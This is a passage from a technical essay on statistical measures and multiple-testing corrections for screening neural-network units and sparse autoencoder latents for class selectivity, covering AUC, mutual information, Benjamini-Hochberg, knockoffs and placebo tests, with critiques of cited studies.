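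Oikarinen and colleagues tested this difference on real units whose correct label was known. They removed half of the positive labels at random and checked whether the score fell by a noticeable amount. It did so for 99% of units with average precision and for only 53% with the AUC. (They treat the label as the predictor and the unit as the target, so these two measures appear in their results as "inverse" versions.)

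Average precision scores are not directly comparable between datasets with different class shares, because the baseline depends on the share. An uninformative unit scores about the share of the class in the dataset, which is 0.33 in the example. If each of the ten other images appeared ten times, average precision would fall from 0.78 to 0.63, while the AUC, the selectivity index and the informedness would stay the same.

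The best-known use of average precision is in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020), which searched language models for "expert" units, defined as neurons that classify a concept with a given average precision. Each of the 1,641 concepts had one set of sentences with the concept and one without, and a unit's score for a sentence was its highest activation on any token. Among the 221,184 units studied in RoBERTa-large, concepts had a median of seven experts with an average precision of at least 0.95. But an uninformative unit's expected average precision is roughly the share of sentences that contain the concept. Since each set could have from 100 to 1,000 sentences, this baseline could in principle be as low as 0.09 or as high as 0.91, and 0.95 is only slightly above the higher figure.

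Scores also depended on the comparison sentences. For 1,344 concepts, the positive sentences contained a keyword in one meaning and the negative sentences didn't contain it, so a unit that responded to the word in any meaning could reach an average precision of 1. For the other 297, the negative sentences contained the same keyword in a different meaning. In the large version of GPT-2, 15% of the easier concepts had a unit with an average precision of at least 0.997, but only 3% of the harder ones had a unit that reached 0.985.

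Researchers still use the measure. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) follows the same approach but ranks sentences by the unit's value at the last token, before the activation function. Many of these values can be negative, but that doesn't affect the ranking.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a yes-or-no label is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits, where *p* is the fraction of images in the class. One third of the images in the example belong to the class, so the entropy is 0.92 bits. Mutual information is the label's entropy minus its average entropy once the activation is known. It is 0 for an uninformative unit and can't exceed the entropy of the label.

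Researchers often estimate mutual information by sorting activations into bins, and the result can depend more on the bins than on the unit. In the example, the mutual information is 0.03 bits with one bin for zero and another for everything above zero, 0.40 bits if the boundary is moved to 3, and 0.49 bits if every distinct value has its own bin. For continuous activations, where no two values are equal, giving each value its own bin would yield the full 0.92 bits for any unit, including a useless one.

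Mutual information detects two-sided responses and units that respond to several classes. It has no sign, so a unit that is silent on a class can score as high as one that responds only to that class.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) builds two scores from mutual information. Knauer and Rodner studied TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, using emergency-department records labelled with diagnostic codes. For each code, they ranked the network's 2,304 neurons by mutual information. A neuron's "surprisal" is minus the logarithm of the share of neurons that score at least as high. Its "selectivity" for a code is its surprisal for that code divided by the sum of its surprisals for all codes. One neuron in the last layer had a surprisal of 6.13 for the congenital malformations code, which corresponds to fifth place, and a selectivity of 0.73.

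Because surprisal depends only on rank, the best neuron always gets the maximum of 7.74, even if all 2,304 neurons are nearly useless. The p-values can't correct for this. After adjustment for the number of neurons and codes tested, even the top rank isn't significant, so a significant result has to come from selectivity, as Knauer and Rodner acknowledge. One neuron had the maximum surprisal for transport accidents but a selectivity of only 0.30, and its p-value was 1.00.

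### Tests of means

The usual tests give very different p-values for the 15 activations in the example. All are two-sided, meaning that they count differences in either direction.

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Equal-variance t-test, or analysis of variance | 0.015 |
| Label permutation, difference in means | 0.018 |
| Mann-Whitney U | 0.06 |
| Welch's t-test | 0.10 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.17 |
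| Chi-squared, active above zero | 0.44 |

A t-test divides the difference between the means by its standard error, which is how much the difference would typically vary from sample to sample. The equal-variance version assumes that both lists have the same spread and uses the pooled standard deviation of 1.96. The standard error is 1.96 × √(1/5 + 1/10) = 1.07, and *t* is 3/1.07 = 2.79.

Welch's version estimates the variance of each group separately and divides it by the number of images in that group. The variance is 10 for the five class images and 1.11 for the ten others, so the standard error is √(10/5 + 1.11/10) = 1.45, which lowers *t* to 2.06. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the five class images, so Welch's test uses about 4.5 degrees of freedom instead of 13, which makes a given *t* less convincing. The equal-variance test looks more certain because the ten tightly grouped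 images lower the pooled variance, which the test then applies to the five scattered ones.

In screening, the activation of a neuron that responds to a class usually varies more within the class than outside it, and the class usually has fewer examples. If the two means were equal and only the spreads differed in this way, a test that assumes equal variances would produce too many false positives.

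Analysis of variance extends the equal-variance *t*-test to many classes. Its statistic, *F*, is the variance between class means divided by the variance within classes. With two lists, *F* is the square of *t*, here 7.8, and the p-value is identical. With more classes, a high *F* means at least one mean differs from the others. It doesn't show which one, and it can be the same for a unit with one strong class and a unit with several weaker ones.

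### Tests of ranks and distributions

The Mann-Whitney test uses *U*, the total from the pairwise count, which is 40 in the example. The AUC is *U* divided by the number of pairs. Software usually computes *U* from ranks, which is much faster than comparing all pairs. In the example, the class images have ranks 3, 10, 13, 14 and 15, where tied values share their average rank. *U* is the sum of these ranks, 55, minus the lowest sum that five inputs can have, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, which gives 40.

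The expected *U* for an uninformative unit is 25, half the number of pairs, with a standard deviation of about 8 after allowing for ties. The observed *U* is 1.9 standard deviations above 25, which gives the p-value of 0.06. The activations of 6 and 8 raise the class mean a great deal, but they affect the ranking no more than 3.1 and 3.2 would. The class image with zero activation shares the lowest rank.

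The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the cumulative curves of the two lists. The distance is the largest vertical gap between them. Two of the five class images and all of the other images have activations of 3 or less, so the gap at 3 is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

This number equals the maximum informedness. At any threshold, the curve of the other inputs is the specificity, and the curve of the class is one minus the recall. The first minus the second is specificity + recall − 1, which is informedness. The largest gap in this direction, the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, therefore always equals the maximum informedness for that class. The p-value of 0.17 comes from standard tables that assume no ties. It is higher than the p-values from the tests of means because this test relies on one point of the curves and allows for any kind of difference.

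Garcia-Gasulla, Parés and colleagues (2017), in *On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction*, used a signed version of the distance to compare the activations of each of 12,416 features of the image classifier VGG16 inside and outside every class of 11 datasets. A positive value means the class is higher at the point of the largest gap. They rejected the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how distributions differ, because they thought it required fitting a distribution to each feature, and the Bhattacharyya distance because it has no sign.

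The sign was useful. In a closely related network, one feature responded to colourful flying animals on branches. In a dataset of 200 bird species, its values were strongly negative for four dull-coloured species that live near water. A negative value only means that the feature's response to a class is low compared with the rest of the dataset, so in a dataset without other birds, the same feature might have a value near zero for these four.

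Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found few values near zero and concluded that most features help distinguish most classes. This is weak evidence, because the largest gap between two finite samples is almost never zero. When a class of 50 images is compared with thousands of others, an uninformative feature has an average distance of about 0.12 in either direction. The average rises to about 0.24 for the smallest class in the study, which has 14 images of knots in wood. The researchers also noticed that datasets with fewer images per class had more extreme values in the early layers.

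### Active counts and label permutation

The chi-squared test reduces each activation to active or inactive and compares the counts with those expected if activity and class were unrelated. With a threshold of zero, the neuron is active on four of five class images and six of ten others. The expected counts are 3.33 and 6.67. For each of the four cells of the table (active or inactive, class or other), the researcher squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The four results add up to 0.6, which gives a p-value of 0.44.

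The test suits units that are either on or off, but its result depends on the threshold. With the threshold at 3, three of five class images and none of the others are active, and the p-value drops to 0.006. But some expected counts are then as low as 1, which is too low for the chi-squared approximation. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't need the approximation, gives 0.02. Even that is too low, because the threshold was chosen after looking at the activations. A fair test would need a threshold that was fixed beforehand or chosen on other data.

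Label permutation needs no formula for the distribution of a measure. The researcher shuffles the labels among the inputs, computes the measure again and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a result at least as extreme as the real one. With 15 images there are only 3,003 ways to choose five as the class, so the researcher can check them all. The difference in means is at least 3 in either direction for 55 of them, which gives a p-value of 0.018. With *U* in place of the difference in means, 175 are at least as extreme, and the p-value is 0.058.

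The permutation test for means agrees with the equal-variance t-test rather than with Welch's because its null hypothesis is that the labels have nothing to do with the activations. Under that hypothesis, both lists have the same spread as well as the same mean. The null hypothesis of Welch's test is only that the means are equal. Shuffling is the appropriate test for ruling out null units, but Welch's p-value of 0.10 is safer for claiming that the class has a higher mean.

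A permutation test can work with any measure, including average precision and maximum informedness, but the researcher has to repeat every choice in each shuffle. If the real score is the best over all thresholds and classes, the score for each shuffle must also be the best over all thresholds and classes.

### Large samples

In a large enough dataset, even a tiny difference between classes has a very small p-value. Suppose a class has *n*₁ = 5,000 inputs, there are *n*₂ = 45,000 others, and a unit has an AUC of 0.53. For an uninformative unit without ties, the standard deviation of the AUC is √((*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1)/(12*n*₁*n*₂)), which is about 0.0043 here. The unit's AUC is 0.03 above 0.5, or about 7 standard deviations (*z* ≈ 7), so the p-value is around 3 in a trillion.

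Yet the unit may be of little use. If both lists are normal with the same spread, an AUC of 0.53 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.11. At the best threshold, 52% of the class and 48% of the other inputs are active. The class makes up 10% of the dataset and 10.8% of the active inputs, a difference nobody would notice when looking through them.

The AUC needed to reach p < 0.05 depends almost entirely on the number of inputs, and mostly on the number in the smaller group. An AUC of 0.508 is enough with 5,000 inputs in one group and 45,000 in the other. The threshold rises to 0.58 with 50 class images among 50,000, and to about 0.82 with groups of five and ten inputs. Ranking units by p-value across classes of different sizes therefore favours units for the larger classes.

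One solution is to require a minimum effect size as well. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* uses the Mann-Whitney test with a cut-off of 0.001, adjusted for the number of neurons, and also requires an AUC above 0.7 or below 0.3. The study has 3,750 human texts and 3,750 AI texts for each text generator. With that many texts, an AUC of about 0.54 would pass the significance test, so the AUC requirement removes most of the weak neurons.

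A unit with a low AUC can still respond strongly to part of a class. A unit that responds strongly to 6% of a class, and to the rest as it does to inputs from other classes, also has an AUC of 0.53. In the dataset of 50,000, that 6% would be the 300 highest-ranked inputs. Top-60 precision would be 1.0, and a person inspecting those inputs might quickly see what they had in common. A minimum AUC of 0.7 would remove this unit along with the useless ones.

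### Inputs that are not independent

All of these p-values are valid only if the inputs are independent. Tokens from the same text aren't, because they share a topic, a style and an author, and in most language models a token's activations also depend on the tokens before it. If a unit happens to be more active on one long text, the test counts hundreds of tokens as separate evidence of a difference between the classes.

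Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tokens per text and *ρ* is the correlation between the activations of two tokens from the same text. Suppose the 50,000 inputs in the last example are tokens from 100 texts of 500 tokens each, and all tokens in a text have the same label. If *ρ* is only 0.1, the design effect is 50.9, so the 50,000 tokens carry about as much information as 980 independent ones. Dividing the *z* of 7 by √50.9 to correct for this gives about 1, which is well within the range of chance.

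The problem is usually worse in video. Twenty seconds at 25 frames per second also make 500 inputs, but neighbouring frames are almost identical. With a correlation of 0.9 between frames, all 500 provide little more information than one. Repeated segments in proteins can also make inputs redundant. Each protein that Pomerants and colleagues studied contains a segment that occurs twice, exactly or with small changes, so many of its amino acids appear in two nearly identical contexts.

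A simple remedy is to pool the activations so that each text or video gives one number. If the labels belong to whole texts, the researcher can also keep the tokens and shuffle labels between texts rather than between tokens. The number of texts then limits how small the p-value can be. With three texts in the class and three outside it, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so a one-sided p-value can't fall below 0.05, however many tokens the texts contain.

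Dependence between tokens doesn't bias the AUC or Cohen's *d* in any particular direction, but it makes them much less certain than they would be with the same number of independent tokens. A unit with an AUC of 0.8 on tokens from two texts may be distinguishing the texts rather than the classes.

### Matching measures to responses

Since each measure is blind to some kinds of response, the choice depends on what a useful unit would look like.

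| Response of the unit | Measures that reveal it | Measures that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly higher on most of the class | AUC, Cohen's *d*, Welch's t, Mann-Whitney | Top-*k* precision, recall at perfect precision |
| Very strong on a small part of the class | Top-*k* precision, recall at perfect precision, top-image class index | AUC, maximum informedness |
| On for most of the class and off elsewhere | Maximum informedness, Kolmogorov-Smirnov, average precision | Chi-squared with a badly placed threshold |
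| On for a rare class and for many other inputs | Average precision (low score) | AUC and maximum informedness (both stay high) |
| Lower on the class than elsewhere | AUC below 0.5, negative *d*, signed Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Selectivity index, top-*k* precision |
| Very high on part of the class and very low on the rest | Kolmogorov-Smirnov, mutual information | AUC, Cohen's *d*, both t-tests |
| High on several classes | Mutual information over all classes, analysis of variance, top-image class index | Selectivity index |

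## False discoveries when thousands of units are tested

Each p-value in the previous section describes one unit and one class, but screening 4,096 units for ten classes takes 40,960 tests. If no unit carries information about any class, each test still has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05, so about 2,048 unit-class pairs would pass by chance. Inspecting them at five minutes each would take about 170 hours.

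### Why most selected units can be null

A cut-off of 0.05 limits the share of null units that pass the test to about 5%, but most of the units that pass can still be null. Suppose that 100 of the 4,096 units are informative about one class and the test has a power of 80%. The test then selects 80 informative units, along with about 200 of the other 3,996 (5%) that pass by chance, so about 71% of the 280 selected units are null.

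The share of false discoveries among the selected units depends heavily on how common informative units are. *False discovery rate regression* (Scott, Kelly and colleagues, 2013) uses a two-groups model, in which a share *c* of the tests come from real effects and the rest from nulls. With a cut-off of 0.05 and a power of 0.8, the share of selected units that are nulls is 0.05(1 − *c*) divided by 0.05(1 − *c*) + 0.8*c*.

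| Informative units among 4,096 | Informative units selected | Null units selected | Null share of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 204 | 96% |
| 100 | 80 | 200 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 155 | 16% |
| 2,048 | 1,638 | 102 | 6% |

When informative units are rare, higher statistical power lowers the share of false discoveries only a little. Carlson (2025) gives an example in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* with about 10,000 latents, of which 100 truly differ between two groups of texts. Even if the test detects all 100, about 83% of the selected latents are false discoveries.

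### Bonferroni and the shuffled maximum

The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/40,960, or about 1.2 in a million. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of selecting at least one null unit, at or below 5%. That probability can't exceed the sum of the null units' separate chances of passing, and 40,960 such chances add up to 0.05.

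The correction has a larger effect when the class is small. With 5,000 class images among 50,000, it raises the AUC required for a unit to pass from 0.508 to about 0.521. With only 50 class images, the required AUC rises from 0.58 to about 0.70. In a large dataset, the correction therefore removes few units that a researcher would want to inspect, and many units with tiny differences still pass.

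Correcting for thousands of tests requires very small p-values, and standard formulas are often unreliable in that range. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) simulated logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no labels, with 500 observations and 200 variables. They tested a variable with no effect, so its p-value should have been 0.001 or lower in 0.1% of the simulations. It was that low in 1.5% to 2.3% of them, depending on the setting. Corrections for multiple testing don't fix this error because they assume the p-values are accurate.

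Permutation avoids the formulas but needs many shuffles. With *K* random shuffles, the p-value is one plus the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels, all divided by *K* + 1. The added one counts the real labels as one possible arrangement, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/(*K* + 1). Reaching the Bonferroni cut-off takes at least 819,199 shuffles per test, and that number is enough only if no shuffle scores as high as the real labels. Even if all the tests share the same shuffles, the researcher has to compute the measure about 34 billion times.

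A cheaper method uses only the highest score from each shuffle:

1. Shuffle the labels among the inputs, using the same shuffle for every unit.
2. Compute the measure for all 40,960 pairs of a unit and a class, and keep the highest value.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times to get 1,000 maxima.
4. Select every pair whose real score is above the 95th percentile of the maxima.

If no unit is informative, the real labels are no different from another shuffle, so their highest score has about a 5% chance of exceeding that percentile. The method therefore also controls the family-wise error rate, but it needs only about 41 million computations. 1,000 shuffles are enough because the method estimates the 95th percentile of one distribution instead of the extreme tail of 40,960 separate ones.

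The scores have to be on a common scale. By chance alone, the AUC varies much more for a class of 50 images than for a class of 5,000, so the maxima would come mostly from the small classes and set too high a threshold for the large ones. Dividing each score's distance from 0.5 by its standard deviation under the null hypothesis makes the scores comparable. Carlson similarly standardises differences between groups of texts, because latents that fire on many texts vary more and would otherwise dominate.

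### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Avoiding even one null unit is a strict requirement for a shortlist that a person will inspect anyway. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a procedure that controls the false discovery rate instead. It sorts the *m* p-values from lowest to highest and gives the p-value at rank *k* a limit of *k* × 0.05/*m*. It then selects every unit up to the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit.

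The following ten p-values show how it compares with the Bonferroni correction, whose cut-off is 0.005 at every rank, and with an uncorrected cut-off of 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | all three |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | all three |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Benjamini-Hochberg, uncorrected |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Benjamini-Hochberg, uncorrected |
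| 5 | 0.022 | 0.025 | Benjamini-Hochberg, uncorrected |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | uncorrected |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.035 | none |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.040 | none |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.045 | none |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.050 | none |

Benjamini-Hochberg selects five units, Bonferroni two and the uncorrected cut-off six. If the fourth p-value had been 0.021, just above its limit, Benjamini-Hochberg would still have selected that unit, because the fifth p-value is within its own limit.

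The limits come from estimating what share of the selected units are null. If all ten units were null, an average of 10 × 0.022 = 0.22 of them would have a p-value of 0.022 or less. Five units do, so the estimated null share among those five is 0.22/5, or 4.4%. Moving the cut-off to 0.041 would add one unit and raise the estimate to 0.41/6, or 6.8%, which is above the 5% target.

The cut-off depends on how many units pass, so it is less strict when many units are informative. Suppose 80 of the 100 informative units in the earlier example have p-values below 0.001. About four of the 3,996 null units will also have p-values that low by chance. The limit at rank 84 is 84 × 0.05/4,096, or just over 0.001, so the procedure selects about 84 units, of which about four are null. The Bonferroni cut-off for the same 4,096 tests is much stricter, at 0.000012.

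The false discovery rate is an average that applies to the list as a whole. Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, explain that a researcher who makes 100 discoveries at a rate of 10% can expect at most 10 to be false. But those 10 may all be in one part of the list. Suppose a researcher tests all ten classes together and selects 8,192 unit-class pairs, which puts the p-value cut-off at 0.01. If one class has no informative units, about 41 of its 4,096 units still pass, all of them false discoveries.

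Scott and colleagues dealt with this problem when they tested thousands of pairs of neurons, from recordings of 128 units in a monkey's visual cortex, for firing together more often than chance would predict. Nearby neurons are more likely to fire together, so the analysis let the expected share of real effects depend on distance and other relationships between the two neurons. It detected roughly 50% more pairs than a standard analysis at the same false discovery rate. A researcher screening several layers of a network could use the same method with depth in place of distance.

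The procedure also needs p-values that can get small enough to pass it. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) compared groups of neurons in image classifiers with random groups of the same size from the same layer. Each comparison used only 19 random groups, so the best a group could do was rank first out of 20, which gives a p-value of 0.05. No group could have passed a correction for many tests on its own. Hod and colleagues therefore combined the ranks of all the groups in a network into one p-value, and applied Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.05 to these combined values. A significant combined result shows that a way of grouping neurons works better than chance, but doesn't identify which groups are responsible. By their measures, the groups were reliably more coherent than random ones for features other than the class label, but not for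 the label itself.

### Correlated units

Units in the same layer are often correlated because several respond to overlapping features. The Bonferroni guarantee holds regardless of correlation, since the chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the chances for the separate tests. But the correction can be much stricter than necessary. If all 4,096 units were copies of one unit, there would be only ten different tests, and a cut-off of 0.005 would be enough.

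The shuffled maximum accounts for correlation between units. Shuffling the labels leaves each row of the activation matrix intact, so correlated units stay correlated in every shuffle and the maxima are lower than they would be for independent units. The gain over Bonferroni can be small. In one of Carlson's datasets, with 758 survey answers and 5,420 latents, Bonferroni selected 97 latents and a related resampling method based on the maximum selected 106.

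Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent and under some kinds of positive dependence. Candès and colleagues note that with other correlations the rate usually stays below its target, but the share of null units among those selected can vary widely from screen to screen. Suppose again that the units are identical copies, and that all 4,096 are null. They then have the same p-value for a given class, so the procedure selects none of them 95% of the time and all of them 5% of the time. The false discovery rate meets the 5% target, but every list a researcher sees is either empty or made up entirely of null units.

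A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence between the tests. It divides the target rate by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, which is about 11.2 for 40,960 tests. This lowers a 5% target to about 0.45%, which can remove many informative units.

### Why the best unit looks better than it is

Correcting for multiple tests changes which units pass, but not their measured effect sizes, which are too high on average. Suppose 50 images belong to a class, 450 do not, and all 4,096 units are null and independent. Each unit's AUC has an expected value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.043. The highest of the 4,096 AUCs will be about 0.66, but the same unit's AUC on new images will be 0.5 on average.

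The inflation also affects informative units. Suppose the units' true AUCs are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest measured AUC will be about 0.69, but that unit's expected AUC on new images is only about 0.56. Each measured AUC combines a real effect with chance, and choosing the highest favours units whose AUCs were raised by chance. Selecting a unit and estimating its effect on the same data is called circular selection.

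Researchers can solve this by selecting units on one part of the data and measuring their AUCs on the other. Since the held-out part played no role in the selection, chance is as likely to lower a selected unit's AUC there as to raise it. The correction for multiple testing also only has to cover the selected units. If the first part yields 50 units for one class, the held-out part needs only 50 tests, and the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.001.

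Splitting the data leaves less for each step. Each half of the 500 images contains only 25 from the class, which raises the standard deviation of the AUC from 0.043 to 0.061. The parts don't have to be equal. Carlson usually holds out 10% to 20% of the texts to check the descriptions of selected latents.

Splitting works only if the researcher makes every choice, including the pooling method, the activation threshold and the class assigned to each unit, before looking at the held-out data. A researcher who measures 50 units on the held-out part and reports only the best has repeated the circular selection with 50 units instead of 4,096. If the inputs are tokens or video frames, all those from one text or video have to go into the same part, or the held-out part will contain near-copies of the selection data.

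Held-out data from the same dataset also share its flaws. The latent that separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones by their final full stops would do so just as well on held-out texts that ended the same way. (A later section covers screens that researchers have checked in this way.)

Calculating p-values that allow for the selection avoids the need for splitting. Candès and colleagues point out that these methods rely heavily on assumptions about how the label depends on the variables, typically a normal distribution with constant variance. A yes-or-no class label doesn't satisfy that assumption.

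### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the false discovery rate without computing p-values. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a unit. It has the same relations to the other units as the original does, but no information about the label beyond what the originals already contain. If a unit predicts the label much better than its knockoff, the unit is probably informative. Barber and Candès developed the method for linear models with more inputs than variables. Candès and colleagues extended it to any relation between the variables and the label, provided the researcher knows the joint distribution of the variables. The procedure has four steps:

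1. Create a knockoff column for each unit without using the labels. Swapping any set of units with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from all the units and all the knockoffs together.
3. For each unit, compute *W*, the size of the unit's coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient.
4. Find the lowest threshold *t* for which one plus the number of units with *W* ≤ −*t*, divided by the number with *W* ≥ *t*, is at most the target rate. Select the units with *W* ≥ *t*.

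The threshold works because a null unit and its knockoff are interchangeable, so the unit's *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of units at or below −*t* therefore estimates how many null units are at or above *t*. If 30 units are at or above *t* and two are at or below −*t*, the estimated proportion of false discoveries is (1 + 2)/30, or 10%. Adding one makes the guarantee exact, but also means that a screen with a target of 10% selects either at least ten units or none.

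In this method, unlike in a class comparison, a unit is null if it carries no information about the label beyond what the other units provide. Two identical units with an AUC of 0.95 are both null, because neither adds anything to the other. Conversely, a unit with an AUC of 0.5 can be non-null. In an example from Candès and colleagues, two coins are flipped and the label is 1 when exactly one lands heads. Neither coin alone is related to the label, but together they determine it completely. Both coins are therefore non-null, though the knockoff method can find them only if the model in step 2 can use the combination.

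If the activations are normally distributed, their covariance matrix is enough to create valid knockoffs. The simplest method, called equicorrelated, gives every standardised unit the same correlation with its own knockoff. This correlation must be high if any units are strongly correlated with each other. For example, if two units have a correlation of 0.99, every unit must have a correlation of at least 0.98 with its knockoff. The originals and knockoffs are then very hard for the model to distinguish. Candès and colleagues warn that the equicorrelated method has very low power when there are many variables.

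### Knockoffs applied to latents in Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to sparse autoencoder latents from Pythia-70M, a small language model. The inputs were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The autoencoder had 32,768 latents, too many to estimate their covariance matrix reliably from so few sentences, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. He used equicorrelated Gaussian knockoffs and a logistic regression that sets many coefficients to zero. At a target false discovery rate of 0.1, 129 latents passed the resulting threshold of 0.158.

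The threshold rule limits how many latents can be on the negative side. One plus the number with *W* ≤ −0.158, divided by 129, is at most 0.1, so at most 11 latents have a *W* that low. If the knockoffs are valid, this large imbalance between the two sides is good evidence that most of the 129 latents each carry information about sentiment that the other 511 don't.

Enkhbayar also concludes that the remaining 75% of the 512 latents "represent noise or spurious correlations". The method can't show this, because a latent can miss the threshold when its effect is weak, when its knockoff is too similar to it, or when another latent carries the same information. The published numbers are weak evidence that some unselected latents are informative. A positive *W* was found for 332 latents, 203 of which were below the threshold, while between 169 and 175 latents had a *W* from −0.158 to zero. If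 all of these unselected latents were null, about equal numbers should fall on each side of zero. The excess of about 30 on the positive side is only about 1.5 standard deviations, so it could be chance, but it doesn't support the conclusion that all the unselected latents are noise.

Five latents had a *W* between −0.445 and −0.297. Enkhbayar describes such latents as misleading and suggests that a simple correlation screen would have selected them, but does not report their correlations. Negative values are expected, since about half of all null latents with a non-zero *W* should have a negative one, and the threshold rule depends on this. An informative latent can also have a negative *W* if the model gives more weight to a very similar knockoff.

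The test checks whether a latent helps predict the label when the other candidates are also used, which is a narrower question than whether the latent is "real", the word in the paper's title. The result depends on which candidates are included. A selected latent might add nothing if the other 32,256 latents were included, and a latent that detects positive reviews perfectly would count as null if the set contained its duplicate. Enkhbayar acknowledges that selection doesn't show a causal effect on the model.

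The study also reports that the average *W* of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average absolute *W* of the rest, and that Cohen's *d* between the two groups was 1.79. Both figures are circular because the groups were formed by *W*. If all 512 values came from one normal distribution with mean zero, the average of the top quarter would be about twice the average absolute value of the rest, and *d* would be about 2.7 by the same formula. The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the sentences used to fit the model, so it doesn't show how well the latents would predict sentiment in new sentences.

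The most serious doubt is whether the knockoffs are valid. The paper's guarantee requires that swapping a latent with its knockoff leave the joint distribution unchanged. The paper states that this guarantee needs no assumption of normality, but it draws the knockoffs from a normal distribution, and latents are usually far from normal. For example, the latent with the third-highest *W* was active on only 5.2% of the sentences, so its activations are mostly zeros, while a Gaussian knockoff has a different non-zero value for almost every sentence. Swapping these two columns would noticeably change the joint distribution.

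It is hard to know how much this matters. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) explains that when the distribution has to be estimated, the knockoffs are only approximate controls and the false discovery rate may exceed the target. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018), however, describes the procedure as remarkably robust and reports simulations that used a mixture of normal distributions to model variables with longer tails. But those variables were continuous, without the large spike at zero that latents have. A more direct test would keep the real activations, generate artificial labels from a few known latents, and count how many other latents the procedure selects. Repeating the analysis with new random knockoffs would also help, because Enkhbayar used only one random seed and another draw could select a different set.

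### Limiting the false share in a single list

Enkhbayar suggests that researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. A false discovery rate of 10% doesn't justify this, because it is an average over repeated studies and the share in any one study can be higher. For example, the rate would be 10% if none of the discoveries were false in half of the studies and 20% were false in the other half.

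Carlson's method limits the share of false discoveries in a single list. It uses the latents of a sparse autoencoder to find differences between groups of texts, such as answers from people who received different information in an experiment. A latent counts as present in a text if it fires on any token. The null hypothesis is that the latent is equally common in both groups, sometimes after adjusting for other characteristics of the participants.

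The method controls the probability of making *k* or more false discoveries. For *k* = 5, it finds a threshold as follows:

1. Multiply each text's deviations from the average by a random number from a standard normal distribution, using the same number for all latents.
2. Add up the results for each latent, and record the fifth-largest total, ignoring signs.
3. Repeat this many times and use the 95th percentile of the recorded totals as the threshold.

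Five or more latents would exceed this threshold by chance about 5% of the time. Using one random number per text preserves the correlations between latents, as shuffling labels does.

Carlson applied the method to the 758 survey answers, in which participants explained inflation in their own words. Some had read an explanation the day before that blamed pent-up demand after the pandemic. With *k* = 5, which limits the probability of five or more false discoveries to at most about 5%, the method selected 162 of the 5,420 latents. A researcher can therefore be about 95% confident that no more than four of the 162, or 2.5%, are false.

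Carlson then shows how to lengthen the list by giving up some of this certainty. A researcher who accepts up to 10% false discoveries can add the 13 latents with the next-highest scores. Even if all 13 are false, the list contains at most 17 false discoveries out of 175, or 9.7%. Adding a 14th would raise the worst case to 18 of 176, just over 10%.

The limit is much weaker when there are few discoveries. In another experiment, with 673 answers, the method selected three latents when it allowed no false discoveries and 17 when it allowed up to four (*k* = 5). Four of 17 is 24%, so a researcher who insisted on at most 10% could report only the list of three. A list with up to four false discoveries needs at least 40 latents to stay within the 10% maximum.

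The guarantee is approximate, because it holds only in large samples and for small values of *k*. Carlson recommends a placebo test, in which the researcher assigns texts to groups at random and checks that the method finds almost no differences. (The next section describes similar controls that use untrained networks.)

Unlike knockoffs, the method tests each latent separately, so several latents can reflect the same difference. In a third experiment, participants read a tweet by someone who had joined a campaign against defunding the police. In one version, the tweet's author had read a newspaper article supporting the campaign before joining. When Carlson allowed no false discoveries, five latents passed. Their descriptions were references to the Washington Post as a source, the word "article", reading an article, articles as persuasive sources, and phrases for what an article says. All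 five may be true discoveries, but together they show little more than that participants who saw this version mentioned the article more often.

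## What screens select when there is nothing to find

The corrections in the previous section work only if the p-values are accurate and the researcher has accounted for every choice they made. A direct check is to run the whole screen on a case where there is nothing to find and count the units it selects. Researchers create such a case either by keeping the trained network and shuffling the class labels among the inputs, or by keeping the labels and using an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights.

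### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

Carlson's placebo test shuffles the labels, which removes any connection between activations and classes. Every unit is then a null unit, so every unit the screen selects is a false positive.

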